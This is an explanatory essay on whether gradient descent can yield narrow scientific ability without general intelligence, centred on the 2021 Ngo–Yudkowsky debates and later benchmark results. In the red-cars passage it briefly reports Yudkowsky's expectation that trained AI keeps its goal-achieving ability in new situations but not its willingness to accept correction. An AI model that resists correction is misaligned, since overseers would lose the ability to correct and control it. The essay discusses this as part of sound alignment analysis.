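# Can Gradient Descent Produce Narrow Scientific Ability Without General Intelligence?

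## What is being asked, and what counts as general intelligence?

Most modern AI systems get their abilities from gradient descent, a training method that adjusts a neural network a little at a time so that it makes fewer errors. Researchers disagree about whether this method can make a system good at science without also making it generally intelligent. For example, could training produce a system that discovers new catalysts as well as a working chemist or better, but that could not run a corner shop or learn a game it had never seen? If so, how good at chemistry could it get before it also gained general abilities?

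No human chemist fits that description. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019), an AI researcher then at Google, explained why people are a poor guide to machines here. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and could have used it to learn much else. A machine may reach the same level of skill in a way that gives it no other abilities.

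The question took its present form in late 2021, in a series of online chats that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published almost unedited. The main speakers were Richard Ngo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk at MIRI. In one chat, Yudkowsky said that Ngo's view seemed to assume that gradient descent can make a system good at anything "without that taking too much general intelligence". Ngo replied that they both accepted the weaker claim that it can produce some capabilities that way. They disagreed about whether scientific ability is one of them.

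### How training works

A neural network consists of many simple numerical units arranged in layers. Numbers that represent a sentence or a molecule pass through the layers and come out as an answer. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and the weights together determine what the network does. The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are random too.

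Gradient descent trains a network by changing its weights. The training program runs an example through the network and measures the error in the answer with a formula called the loss. It then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and *η* sets the step size. The program repeats this over an enormous number of examples.

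Gradient descent does not specify how the network should arrive at its answers. A memorised rule that fits the examples and a general method both lower the loss. Chollet mentions image classifiers that rely on surface texture, a shortcut that works well enough on the training pictures. We therefore cannot tell from the description of gradient descent alone whether the networks it produces will be narrow or general.

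The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages in which developers train language models. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large and varied collection. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and leaves the model with a broad store of information. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples from one area, such as radiological images or, in the case imagined here, records of chemical reactions. In reinforcement learning, the system attempts tasks without being shown example answers, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often do the scoring.

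Developers could build the chemistry system in two ways. They could start from random weights and train only on molecules and reactions, or they could take a model already trained on a large part of the internet and specialize it in chemistry with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The second kind of model might look like a specialist in use, but because its training was broad, its success would be weak evidence about what narrow training can do alone.

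### Four senses of general intelligence

General intelligence is roughly the ability to learn and solve problems across many unfamiliar domains. Researchers define it more precisely in at least four ways, and a system that meets one definition may not meet another.

The plainest is breadth of performance, or how many kinds of task a system does well. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who boiled some 70 definitions down to one in 2007, settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators should measure breadth and drop the idea of an underlying intelligence altogether. They define the generality of a model as its average score over a distribution of tasks. For a finite list of tasks that is

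*G* = Σ *Q*(*t*) · *f*(*t*),

where *f*(*t*) is the model's score on task *t*, between 0 and 1, and *Q*(*t*) is the share of the total that the task makes up.

A system's generality then depends heavily on *Q*. Suppose the chemistry system scores 1 on every chemistry problem and 0 on everything else. If chemistry makes up 90% of the tasks, its generality is 0.9; if chemistry makes up 1%, its generality is 0.01. This difficulty comes up in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, under general-purpose AI because people can adapt such models to many tasks, including designing new peptides. Most people would call AlphaFold 3 specialized.

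An average score also doesn't show which tasks a model fails. Dhar and colleagues point out that two models may have the same mean score even though one fails on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They add a measure of how success falls as difficulty rises, which favours a model that solves nearly everything up to some difficulty and little beyond it. But the measure seems usable only for comparing models of similar strength. Under their formula, a model that solves everything up to a high difficulty counts as less general than one that solves everything only up to a low difficulty, because its successes are spread over a wider range.

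The psychological concept of general intelligence comes from test statistics. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even apparently unrelated ones, and he proposed a common factor behind the scores. This general factor, or *g*, is a statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. It describes differences within a group of test-takers, so a system considered alone cannot have a general factor. Researchers can apply the same statistics to language models by treating each model as a test-taker. The chemistry system would be an outlier in such a group, with one very high score and low scores elsewhere.

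A general factor also doesn't show why test scores correlate. Chollet compares the factor to physical fitness. If researchers tested many people on sprinting, marathon running, swimming and basketball throws, the results would correlate, and the data would contain a "physical *g*". Yet fitness depends on many separate things, and even the fittest person could not survive on Venus. Intelligence tests likewise contain only tasks that people can do, so a factor drawn from them is general only across tasks of that kind.

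Chollet's own definition of intelligence is based on learning. He argues that a system may be highly skilled at a task only because its developers gave it built-in knowledge or a lot of data. His example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years' worth of play at the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. It could play only a reduced version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people well below champion level found reliable ways to win within days.

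He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill over some range of tasks, taking into account how much the new situations differ from the old ones. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks nobody prepared them for, the one that becomes more skilled is more intelligent. Sample efficiency, a closely related term, is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. On this account, generality comes in degrees. A program that sorts new photographs of cats and dogs has a little, and a car that can drive itself anywhere would have more. People have more still, because they can handle tasks that share only abstract features with anything they have met before.

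Chollet's formal version separates the process that acquires skills from the "skill program" it produces. When developers train a network to play one game, the training algorithm counts as the intelligent system, and the finished network is its frozen product. So gradient descent could be a very general learner, able to master almost any task given enough data, while each network it produces is narrow. The chemistry question is whether the network could learn a new game by itself after the chemists have finished training it.

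Yudkowsky uses "generality" to describe something inside the system. In the first chat, he and Ngo discussed how shallow patterns differ from deep ones. Shallow patterns are the many memorised regularities that fail outside the training data. Deep patterns are a much smaller number of reusable ways of reasoning that carry over to new domains. Yudkowsky used arithmetic to illustrate the difference. A model might complete "27 * 18" correctly but be unable to give the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18, because it has stored the product without anything resembling the concept. He immediately conceded that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had shown that those two abilities are closer than the example suggests.

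The same exchange yielded a rough test, which is to give the system a problem slightly outside its training data and see whether it fails. Yudkowsky gave no other way to measure depth, and he admitted to having had little luck explaining to anyone what the deep patterns are. This sense is therefore the hardest to check. His side of the argument depends on it, since a system could score badly on breadth and still contain reasoning that would work on other kinds of problems if it were applied to them.

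Ngo used the term more loosely. In a 2022 interview with Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he said people know the general shape of the concept but do not understand the mechanism behind it. He included the ability to handle a wide range of environments, learn quickly, and act coherently over weeks or months. He suggested that memorised heuristics can be enough in a narrow domain, but that these abilities all require a system that gets "more out of less". Coherence over time does not fit neatly into any of the other senses of general intelligence, and it is a good part of what running a shop requires. In the 2021 discussion, Ngo had imagined an agent trained on experiments lasting hours or days. It would be very good at finding patterns in the results, but would forget what it was doing if left running for a month.

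The language models of early 2026 were very general in the breadth of their performance but narrow by Chollet's definition. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the leading systems matched or beat experts on standard tests ranging from undergraduate law and chemistry to graduate-level science. In March, ARC Prize (2026), a nonprofit that builds tests around Chollet's definition, released a set of games with no instructions and no stated rules or goals. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the games also avoid language and outside knowledge, so players have to find out by experiment what each game is about. People could solve all the games, while frontier AI scored 0.26%.

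That gap closed within six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that the new model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software also preserved its internal reasoning between steps. With that software, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, based on human figures from about 500 members of the public. So a machine can now learn unfamiliar games from as little experience as people need, at least for games of this type. ARC Prize does not call it artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed mechanics and closed goals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the broader concern that a test built on one class of puzzle may measure only aptitude for that class. Astra is also a broadly trained language model, so its success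 at games is little evidence of whether a network trained only on molecules would acquire the same ability.

### Possibility and ceiling

The original question has two parts. The first is whether gradient descent can produce narrow scientific ability, meaning strong performance in a science without matching performance in other domains. The second is how high the ceiling of narrow training is, or the highest level of scientific ability that training can reach without also producing much general intelligence. The natural scale for this ceiling is the human range, the span from the least to the most able people at a task.

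Even if gradient descent can produce narrow scientific ability, it remains an open question how capable a narrow system can become. The chemistry system might predict reaction yields superbly but never do anything a graduate student would recognise as research, which would put the limit near or below the bottom of the human range. It might instead surpass every living chemist, or stop somewhere between a weak student and a Nobel laureate. The limit also depends on which sense of general intelligence is meant, and on how much of it counts as "much". A superb chemistry system that learned new games slowly would be narrow by Chollet's standard, but not by Yudkowsky's if its chemistry relied on reasoning that would work equally well in a shop.

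Both parts of the question concern what people are likely to build with methods like today's, and in what order. Yudkowsky readily granted that a superintelligence, or engineers with a textbook from the future, could deliberately build almost any kind of mind. His doubts were about what gradient descent would produce first.

Whether narrow scientific ability can come before general intelligence matters for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. Ngo hoped that AI would become very good at understanding the world, and at alignment research in particular, before it became very good at pursuing its own goals over long periods. If narrow training can produce strong enough scientific ability, people could use such systems for hard research, including research on the safety of later systems, before any AI can act capably across the whole world. If it can't,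 an AI able to give that help would already have the general abilities that make it dangerous. In a note after one of the chats between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Soares attributed much of their disagreement to whether "deep generality" is a sound concept and whether acquiring it would quickly take AI systems from harmless to frightening. He thought they also disagreed about how much politics and the harmless systems could achieve before that happened.

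## Why would it be odd for narrow AI to stop within the human range?

Ngo suspected that Yudkowsky's views implied a very unlikely limit on what narrow training could achieve. Yudkowsky had said that narrow AI would not overtake people at scientific research, but he had also argued for years that all people are close together in intelligence. If narrow AI becomes better at research than some people but never better than the best, its limit must fall within a range that Yudkowsky considered tiny.

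That gap comes from Yudkowsky's earlier writing, in which a "village idiot" and Einstein stand at the two ends of the human range. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, summarises the idea. In Yudkowsky's view, an ordinary person and Einstein are almost level, while mice and chimpanzees are immensely far apart, whether we compare neurons, brain structure or the amount of evolution that separates them. People tend to think the two gaps are about the same size. He therefore expected AI to go from dull to brilliant much faster than most forecasters expected. Ngo based an objection on the same picture.

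### Ngo's three claims and Yudkowsky's reply

The objection began as a thought experiment in a document Ngo wrote in September 2021. He imagined a species with no more general intelligence than a chimp, but as well adapted to abstract reasoning and technology as chimps are to physical survival. Ngo claimed that this species would be better than humans at research and would even make progress in new areas of science, much as a chimp can find its way around a landscape it has never seen. If Yudkowsky thought the species would beat a society of village idiots but not ordinary human science, he would have to explain why the gap between village idiot and Einstein mattered so much here and so little elsewhere. Ngo admitted that the thought experiment was weird and might not add much to anyone's intuitions about AI.

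In the chat that MIRI published in February 2022, Yudkowsky said he had not understood the part about village idiots. Ngo then restated the argument without the imaginary species, as three claims:

1. AI systems will be better at scientific research than village idiots before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI).
2. Village idiots still have the core of general intelligence, which Yudkowsky says chimps lack.
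3. It would be surprising if the research ability of narrow AI fell in the small gap between village idiots and Einsteins, since both are general intelligences with very similar brains.

If the least able people lacked the core of general intelligence, there would be a natural boundary inside the human range, and narrow AI might well match everyone below it and nobody above it. The claim that everyone in the range has the core rules out such a boundary. Ngo offered to use a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence as the example instead, in case Yudkowsky doubted that a village idiot had the core.

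Yudkowsky replied that he could not easily picture a mind only as general as a chimp's doing superhuman science. At that point, he took Ngo's core hypothesis to be that gradient descent can make such a mind superhuman at any skill. Ngo's argument doesn't require this hypothesis, which would mean that narrow training has no ceiling. Ngo assumed only that a ceiling exists and asked where it was likely to be.

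Yudkowsky then conceded that the human range seemed a little broader than he used to think, because DeepMind's Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional level to beating the world's best. But his main answer was that the ceiling for narrow AI probably lies below the village idiot. Ngo called this a strong prediction. His answer avoids the coincidence completely, but only by denying that narrow AI will do research better than the least able people. Yudkowsky said he hadn't thought much about the question before, and described the alternative as something he did not expect rather than as impossible.

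### GPT-3 against a 10th-percentile person

Ngo tried to test the prediction on an existing system, OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3. He expected that with the right prompt it would produce some interesting and not entirely nonsensical statements about advanced science, which would be very hard to get from a village idiot. Neither man was sure that GPT-3 really was better at this, but Ngo thought it plausible, and more so for GPT-4.

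They soon found that they were picturing different people. Yudkowsky said a stereotypical village idiot may be a general intelligence with some parts damaged or missing, while Ngo seemed to want something more like a *Homo erectus* with language. Ngo settled on a person at the 10th percentile. Yudkowsky thought such a person was far more capable than GPT-3. Ngo agreed about common sense but was much less confident about abstract scientific reasoning.

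Ngo proposed giving the person an economics textbook to study for a month, then comparing their answers with GPT-3's on what inflation is, whether it rises when the government prints money, and what happens to a price when supply increases. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from a textbook. He said a fair comparison would have the person read perhaps a thousand Reddit arguments about inflation, write new ones, and have a judge say whether they sounded real. He guessed that after a year of paid practice with an editor, the person could write more convincing nonsense about economics than GPT-3 did, still without understanding any economics. He also pointed out that many people at this level could learn to multiply six-digit numbers by hand, which GPT-3 could not do.

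The quarrel over fair conditions reflected a disagreement about whether answering questions is relevant to scientific ability. Yudkowsky was willing to call GPT-3 superhuman at rearranging sentences about economics, but he thought this was as irrelevant to scientific talent as a calculator's perfect arithmetic. Ngo asked about a later model that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky asked whether its arguments would be new. If it had picked them up from the internet, it could debate well and still be unable to do science. He said GPT-3 lacked, for example, the ability to invent a handaxe when nobody had ever seen one. Ngo doubted that 10th-percentile people invent handaxes, and he wasn't sure that most economics professors have come up with good arguments that no colleague had made before.

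Published papers could not settle the disagreement either. Yudkowsky believed that much of the scientific literature is empty, and he found a news story about three MIT students who had fooled journals with machine-made text. Ngo concluded that this position was not unreasonable but made it harder to find tests on which the two would predict different results.

Ngo and Yudkowsky were also comparing two performances at the bottom of the scale. Ngo had said that a 10th-percentile person is very unlikely to contribute to scientific progress. If research ability means contributing to science, then GPT-3 and this person both scored about zero. The two can be ranked on an easier measure, such as answering exam questions, but Yudkowsky denied that such a measure captures research. Ngo's first claim depends on a measure that both sides accept as science and on which the least able people score above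 zero, but they never found one.

Some data on the easier measure already existed. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including economics. It got 43.9% right. Unspecialised workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, got 34.5%, and guessing would give 25%. The researchers estimated that experts would score about 89.8%. So GPT-3 did better than people who had not studied the subjects, which is roughly what Ngo thought.

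But Yudkowsky had allowed the person some training, and the detailed results resemble his description of a well-read system without much depth. GPT-3 scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, hardly better than guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues showed that it could complete the list of arithmetic operations in their correct order and then give the value of (1 + 1) × 2 as 3. The average score, at least, was rising fast. In December 2021, *Scaling Language Models* reported 60% on the same test for Gopher, a newer model from DeepMind.

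Geerling, Mateer and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT has Aced the Test of Understanding in College Economics*, came close to running Ngo's quiz. In February 2023 they gave ChatGPT two standard 30-question multiple-choice tests. It got 19 right in microeconomics and 26 in macroeconomics. American students average 12.77 and 14.19 after a semester's course, only three or four more than before it. ChatGPT's scores would put it in the 91st and 99th percentiles of students who had finished the course. Some of the questions may have been in its training data, but a 10th-percentile adult with a textbook and a month to study would probably have scored lower. Ngo's hunch about the quiz therefore looks right, at least for a slightly later model. The result does not contradict Yudkowsky's ceiling, because he had said beforehand that answers of this kind would not count as science.

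### The argument as a probability

Numbers make Ngo's surprise easier to examine. Suppose scientific ability runs from 0 to 100, and the ceiling of narrow training is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale. If the human range is 2 units wide, the ceiling has a 2% chance of falling inside it. If the range is 20 units wide, the chance is 20%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such a scale.

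If the human range runs from 50 to 52, the ceiling has a 50% chance of falling below it, a 2% chance of falling within it and a 48% chance of falling above it. Someone who is certain that narrow AI will not surpass the best people can rule out the 48%, which leaves a 96% chance (50/52) that the ceiling is below everyone, where Yudkowsky put it. Someone who is certain that narrow AI will beat the least able people can rule out the 50%, and should be 96% confident (48/50) that it will also surpass the best, which is roughly what Ngo expected.

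Both positions are therefore consistent. The argument makes it unlikely that narrow AI will stop within the human range, but gives no reason to think it will stop below that range rather than above it. The argument is also much weaker if the human range is wide. With a width of 20 and the same starting point, someone who accepts that narrow AI will beat the least able people should think there is a 40% chance that it will stop before it passes the best, so stopping there would not be odd.

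The weak point is the assumption that the ceiling is equally likely to fall anywhere, because this depends on the choice of scale. Two people might be 2 units apart on a scale of brain differences and 60 apart on a scale of discoveries made. Ngo thought the gap was small because people have similar brains, but that similarity is in the causes of their abilities, and a ceiling is a limit on performance. To connect the two, he needs a scale on which people are close together and the limits of gradient descent are also spread roughly evenly, but the exchange doesn't include one.

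### Ways to avoid the coincidence

Yudkowsky put the ceiling below the whole human range, and he had a reason beyond convenience. He described science as requiring some very shallow steps, many medium ones and an occasional very deep one, and as not working unless all of them are available. A system that couldn't take the deep steps would then do no science at all, rather than mediocre science.

He was also pretty sure that GPT-4 would not start producing sound and correct science papers, and his answer for GPT-5 was still largely "nope". But he added that if training ever did produce such papers, the system had probably gone beyond safe shallowness along the way. An AI's success at science would then count as evidence that it was no longer narrow. To test his ceiling, we need to measure how general a system is by something other than its success at science.

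Ngo expected the ceiling for narrow AI to lie above the human range. In his document, he listed chess, Go, StarCraft, Dota and protein folding as challenges that AI had met with far less generality than people had thought it would need. He expected the pattern to continue through theorem-proving, programming and many types of scientific research. In the chat, he added that instincts specific to one domain can take a mind a long way, as in football, art or music. Nothing about Go made human level a natural stopping place, and Go programs went straight past it.

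On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's language model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, argues that it is lucky that superhuman research has arrived before broad autonomy in the real world. However, Claude's training was very broad, so the proof doesn't show that a system with little general intelligence could have found it.

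The human range may also simply be wide. Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher who commented on Ngo's document, compared a population to a search over random variations, in which the best of a billion people will be much better than the average. Ngo answered that people all belong to one interbreeding species, which keeps their brains similar, at least at the top of the range, though things can break at the bottom. Barnes replied that differences in how individuals develop might still produce large gaps.

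If the range of human ability were wide, Yudkowsky wouldn't need a coincidence to explain why AI stopped within it, but he would have to give up his forecast that AI will pass quickly from dull to brilliant. If AI gains 2 units of ability a year, it crosses a range of 2 units in one year and a range of 20 units in ten. During those ten years, it would seem to have stopped at human level while still improving. Finding AI within the human range at a given date is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling there.

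All of this treats scientific ability as one quantity, which it may not be. A system could recall more chemistry than any chemist but design experiments worse than a first-year student, so it would have no single position between the village idiot and Einstein. Different fields could also have different ceilings. Suppose there are 50 fields, each with an independent 2% chance of a ceiling inside the human range. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Narrow AI stalling at human level would therefore need explaining only if it happened in many fields rather than a few.

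Yudkowsky had already drawn this kind of distinction in a comment on the 2021 document, where he said he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends, but not with one designing nanomachinery, which he considered a different order of problem. In the chat, he and Ngo agreed that mathematics is probably shallower than science. He never meant his low ceiling to cover proofs, so the events of November 2026 don't refute it, though they did alarm him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as expecting the same methods to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test. Much of experimental science might eventually fit that description, though laboratory tests are slower and more expensive than checking a proof by computer.

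Finally, something might hold the ceiling near human level. The 2% figure assumes that human ability has no special significance for training, but language models learn mostly from what people have written. If we give a 30% chance to some cause that keeps the ceiling inside the human range, and otherwise let it fall anywhere, the probability of a ceiling inside the range becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 31%. Even moderate confidence in such a cause affects the estimate far more than whether the range is 2 units wide or 5. But the cause would have to stop progress before the level of the best scientists, not just slow it.

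### Is humanity barely able to do science?

Later in the chat, Ngo asked how much slower science would go if everyone's IQ were 30 points lower. That would lower the average to about the level of today's lowest 2%. Yudkowsky answered that such a civilisation might never reach AGI. Ngo thought this counted against Yudkowsky's model, since it would be a surprising coincidence if humans were within 30 points of getting stuck.

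Yudkowsky replied that it was no coincidence, because humanity is the species that finds science barely possible. If less intelligence had been enough, less intelligent people would have developed science earlier, and they would be the ones having this conversation. The argument depends on evolution being much slower than culture. Intelligence rises over millions of years until some population can just manage to build a civilisation, and everything from the first farms to computers follows before evolution can add much more intelligence. The philosopher Bostrom put the idea more strongly in *Science AMA series*, an online question-and-answer session, where he called humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization".

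If Yudkowsky is right, he can answer the challenge in Ngo's document. Near a threshold, a small difference in ability makes a large difference to results, so a tiny difference between the brains of a village idiot and Einstein could have a decisive effect on their scientific work. This answer also creates a problem for Ngo's argument, because the human range would then be very wide when measured by scientific results, and it would no longer be odd for narrow AI to reach a ceiling inside it.

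Ngo objected that humanity is the species barely able to build a civilisation, which is different from being barely able to do physics. People could get better spears and ploughs by tinkering, but nobody would have reached relativity that way. Evolution's slow pace may explain why humans are only just clever enough to farm, but it doesn't obviously explain why they should also be only just clever enough for physics, unless the two thresholds are close together. Yudkowsky accepted that the gap between them seems quite narrow. He suggested that better nutrition, larger populations and perhaps some recent natural selection may have helped people cross it.

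Ngo's objection is weaker than it looks. The threshold for science must be at least as high as the one for civilisation, because science needs a civilisation to support it, and no higher than the human level, because humans do science. If humans are only just above the threshold for civilisation, the threshold for science must lie in the small gap between. Barnes's comment suggests that a species could reach both thresholds because civilisation makes its population much larger, so its cleverest members are much cleverer than before.

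The argument then depends on the premise that humans were only just intelligent enough for civilisation. *How minimal is our intelligence?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this premise on timing. Cities needed grain that would keep for years, and the Fertile Crescent had an unusual variety of suitable grasses. Farming took off there once the climate settled after the last glacial period, about 12,000 years ago. An earlier warm period, from about 130,000 to 110,000 years ago, produced no cities. The post's explanation is that people then relied on fish for a fatty acid the brain needs, because they could not yet make it from other foods, and so could not easily leave the wet parts of Africa. On this account, humans might have been intelligent enough for civilisation long before they built one.

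The diet explanation is speculative, but the general point about climate is good. Yudkowsky could still reply that a delay of 100,000 years is short compared with the roughly seven million since the ancestors of humans and chimps separated, so humans could be close to the threshold by evolutionary standards. But the argument from timing gives no figure for how close, such as 30 IQ points.

Even if the level of general intelligence needed for science is just below ours, that is the level needed by brains that evolved mainly to do other things. Ngo's imaginary species evolved for science, and gradient descent can likewise train a network directly on scientific problems. Such a network might need much less general intelligence for research than people do, or it might need just as much if research consists largely of general reasoning. We can't learn which from human history, because no human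 scientist had a brain that evolved specifically for science.

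## Does science need the reasoning that makes a mind general?

Yudkowsky thought that research consists largely of general reasoning, so an AI good enough at science would already have most of what it needs to be good at other things. Ngo thought scientific ability and general reasoning go together in people mainly because of how people evolved. Nobody in 2021 knew in detail how a brain or a large network does science, so the two men argued from analogies, from what particular scientific tasks require, and from the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

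### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky asked Ngo to consider an AI that drives red cars very well. It has never trained on blue cars, but it could drive one with little or no change, because steering and braking don't depend on the paint. Training it to refuse blue cars wouldn't remove that ability. Gradient descent finds whatever patterns solve the training problems. He argued that if the patterns for doing science are close to those for acting in the world, training on science will produce both.

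The analogy shows that a short list of training tasks doesn't guarantee a narrow network. But it relies on everyone already knowing that paint doesn't affect driving, whereas Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how closely proving theorems resembles, say, managing people. If we compare driving cars with flying helicopters instead, the same argument suggests that the skills stay fairly separate.

In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, a later chat in the same series, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah used the analogy against Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had argued that good behaviour learned in safe situations would not carry over to dangerous ones, because the two are too different. Shah replied that Yudkowsky would rightly reject this reasoning about cars, since training a robot only on blue cars does not ensure that it drives red ones badly. Yudkowsky answered that he expected the ability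 to achieve goals to carry over, but not the willingness to accept correction. He therefore needs to explain why some of what a network learns carries over to new situations and some doesn't.

Yudkowsky's reason was simplicity. In the second chat with Ngo, he said that a very simple pattern can generalise across weak similarities, and that the human brain is large but the structure that makes it work is small. If a person finds food in one environment and then in a quite different one, something inside them must be searching for actions that end in food, whatever the starting point. Yudkowsky thought people use the same kind of search to chip a handaxe, manipulate a rival and prove a theorem, where a mathematician sets up smaller results as steps towards the one they want.

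People reuse such reasoning, since their brains did not evolve to do mathematics. But it is an assumption that gradient descent will find the same compact pattern when it trains a network on mathematics alone. Ngo gave a reason to doubt this, which he called the genomic bottleneck. A genome can't hold what an adult knows, so every person has to learn about the world afresh, and evolution had to favour brains that learn well in general. A network has no such bottleneck, because training writes knowledge directly into the weights. Yudkowsky agreed that the bottleneck helps explain why humans generalise, and thought a theorem-prover built without anything like it would probably take longer to generalise to dangerous abilities.

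In his September 2021 document, Ngo described a continuous spectrum from memorisation to general intelligence, so he did not accept a sharp division between shallow and deep patterns either. He argued that to memorise more and more patterns, a system has to start understanding them abstractly and inferring some parts from others. A table of every product of two three-digit numbers, for example, has 810,000 entries, but the rules of long multiplication fit on a page. Yudkowsky called Ngo's account correct, but said that one could believe it and still doubt that networks like GPT-3 would ever reach human depth. Ngo admitted that he had adopted his view after the GPT models appeared, and that his earlier view had been closer to Yudkowsky's.

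A system that gains depth gradually may still not stay narrow. Ngo hoped for a mind that understands mathematics more deeply than people do "but perhaps only understands maths". For Yudkowsky, a pattern is deep when it carries over to new domains, so a deep but narrow mind hardly makes sense in his terms. The two could therefore agree that training would steadily deepen a system's understanding of mathematics and still disagree about whether anything else would come with it.

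### Two opposite biases

Yudkowsky believed that people who don't know what proving a theorem requires will predictably overestimate how separate it is from other abilities. In a later chat, he compared this to looking at a watch. Someone who sees only the outside might think the minute hand and the second hand are unconnected, when they share a battery and a timing mechanism, and a few gears make them move at different speeds.

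Ngo suspected the opposite bias, that we tend to lump different human abilities together as one thing when we don't know how they work. Yudkowsky agreed and gave an example. Someone who had never heard of eyes, ears or the separate brain areas for sight and hearing would be too quick to assume that any sentient being must both see and hear.

If both biases exist, not knowing the mechanism is no reason to expect either connected or separate abilities. Yudkowsky needs evidence that the bias towards separation is stronger. He claimed that learning any detailed model of intelligence would move a person towards his view, but Ngo said that the more he had learned about how humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees, the less he expected AI to follow the same course.

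Yudkowsky's better evidence was GPT-3. Years earlier, he had pointed out to the economist Robin Hanson that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet they design cars. GPT-3 then generalised more, from a simpler design, than even Yudkowsky had argued for. Ngo accepted this as evidence for Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's, but noted that GPT-3 could do a range of reasoning tasks while hardly pursuing goals at all. This suggests that a network can have some abilities without others that accompany them in people.

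### From proofs to nanomachines

The two men agreed more about particular tasks. Both thought proving theorems probably needs the least general reasoning, followed by analysing data others have gathered, then by forming hypotheses and designing experiments, and finally by inventing a technology such as nanomachinery.

A formal proof is a chain of steps, each permitted by fixed rules, so a computer can check it. The system that finds it needs no model of the physical world and doesn't have to explain its reasoning. Yudkowsky thought such a system might resemble AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. In AlphaZero, a network recognises promising moves, while a separate search procedure looks ahead and chooses which sequences of moves to explore. If the search procedure guides the work, the network may not have to learn to pursue goals.

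He therefore conceded that a shallow mind might, for example, prove the abc conjecture, a statement about whole numbers whose proof was then in dispute. It might do this by memorising a great many patterns from self-play. Its "sheer width of memory and sheer depth of search" would make up for never understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but his model of intelligence did not rule it out.

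A network that can only judge the next step of a proof might still be enough for a computer to find the whole proof by search. In an invented example with 50 possible moves at each step and a 20-step proof, there are 50²⁰ sequences to try, or about 10³⁴. If the network can reliably cut the 50 moves to the best 2, about a million sequences remain, which a computer can search easily. The method fails if the proof depends on a new concept that isn't among the 50 moves.

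In the later chat, Ngo predicted that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly." Yudkowsky largely agreed, but thought mathematics was perhaps not as shallow as Go, and noted that AI had mastered Go but not mathematics. Ngo expected mathematics to need new techniques, but a smaller change than Go had needed after chess.

A system that analyses existing data, such as the records of a particle collider, has to infer what in the physical world caused them. No proof checker can verify its answer, so people usually have to understand and judge it. Ngo thought that modelling the world is a matter of degree. Some physics problems are barely distinguishable from mathematics, and collider results are very unlike what a person sees and hears while moving around a room.

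Yudkowsky accepted that this kind of work is less demanding than full science in one important way, since a system that only studies observations it had no part in producing never needs to consider the effects of its own actions. He still thought that training might produce the reasoning of an active scientist, if that happened to be a simple way to solve the problem. Ngo thought this unlikely for self-awareness in particular, which is built into nearly every organism but would be hard for an AI to acquire without strong pressure from training. Neither offered evidence about how often training produces abilities that the task doesn't require.

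Designing experiments involves thinking about one's own actions. Suppose a catalyst stops working, and a chemist suspects either an impurity or overheating. If the chemist repeats the reaction unchanged, it will fail in both cases. With purer ingredients at the same temperature, it should succeed if the impurity was to blame and fail if the heat was. A result *R* is informative only if *P*(*R* | impurity) differs from *P*(*R* | overheating). To find a good experiment, the chemist has to imagine possible actions, predict their results under each hypothesis and choose one whose result will help distinguish the hypotheses. Everyday planning has the same form, which is the best support for Yudkowsky's view that science and action draw on the same abilities.

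Ngo replied that an agent can have a little of this ability, and that good science needs much less of it than running a company. Yudkowsky thought the amount mattered less than the machinery needed to have any of it. He said that asking people in the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine is not much different from asking them for a hundred million. But he allowed for an intermediate kind of system that reasons about causes only within one preprogrammed domain.

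If a laboratory robot can choose among 10 solvents, 20 temperatures and 30 catalysts, it has 6,000 possible experiments, and a statistical program without general intelligence can estimate which would be most informative. General intelligence may well be needed to think of an experiment outside those options, or a new instrument to run it with. The disagreement about experiments is therefore largely about how much of science people can reduce to choosing from a fixed set of options.

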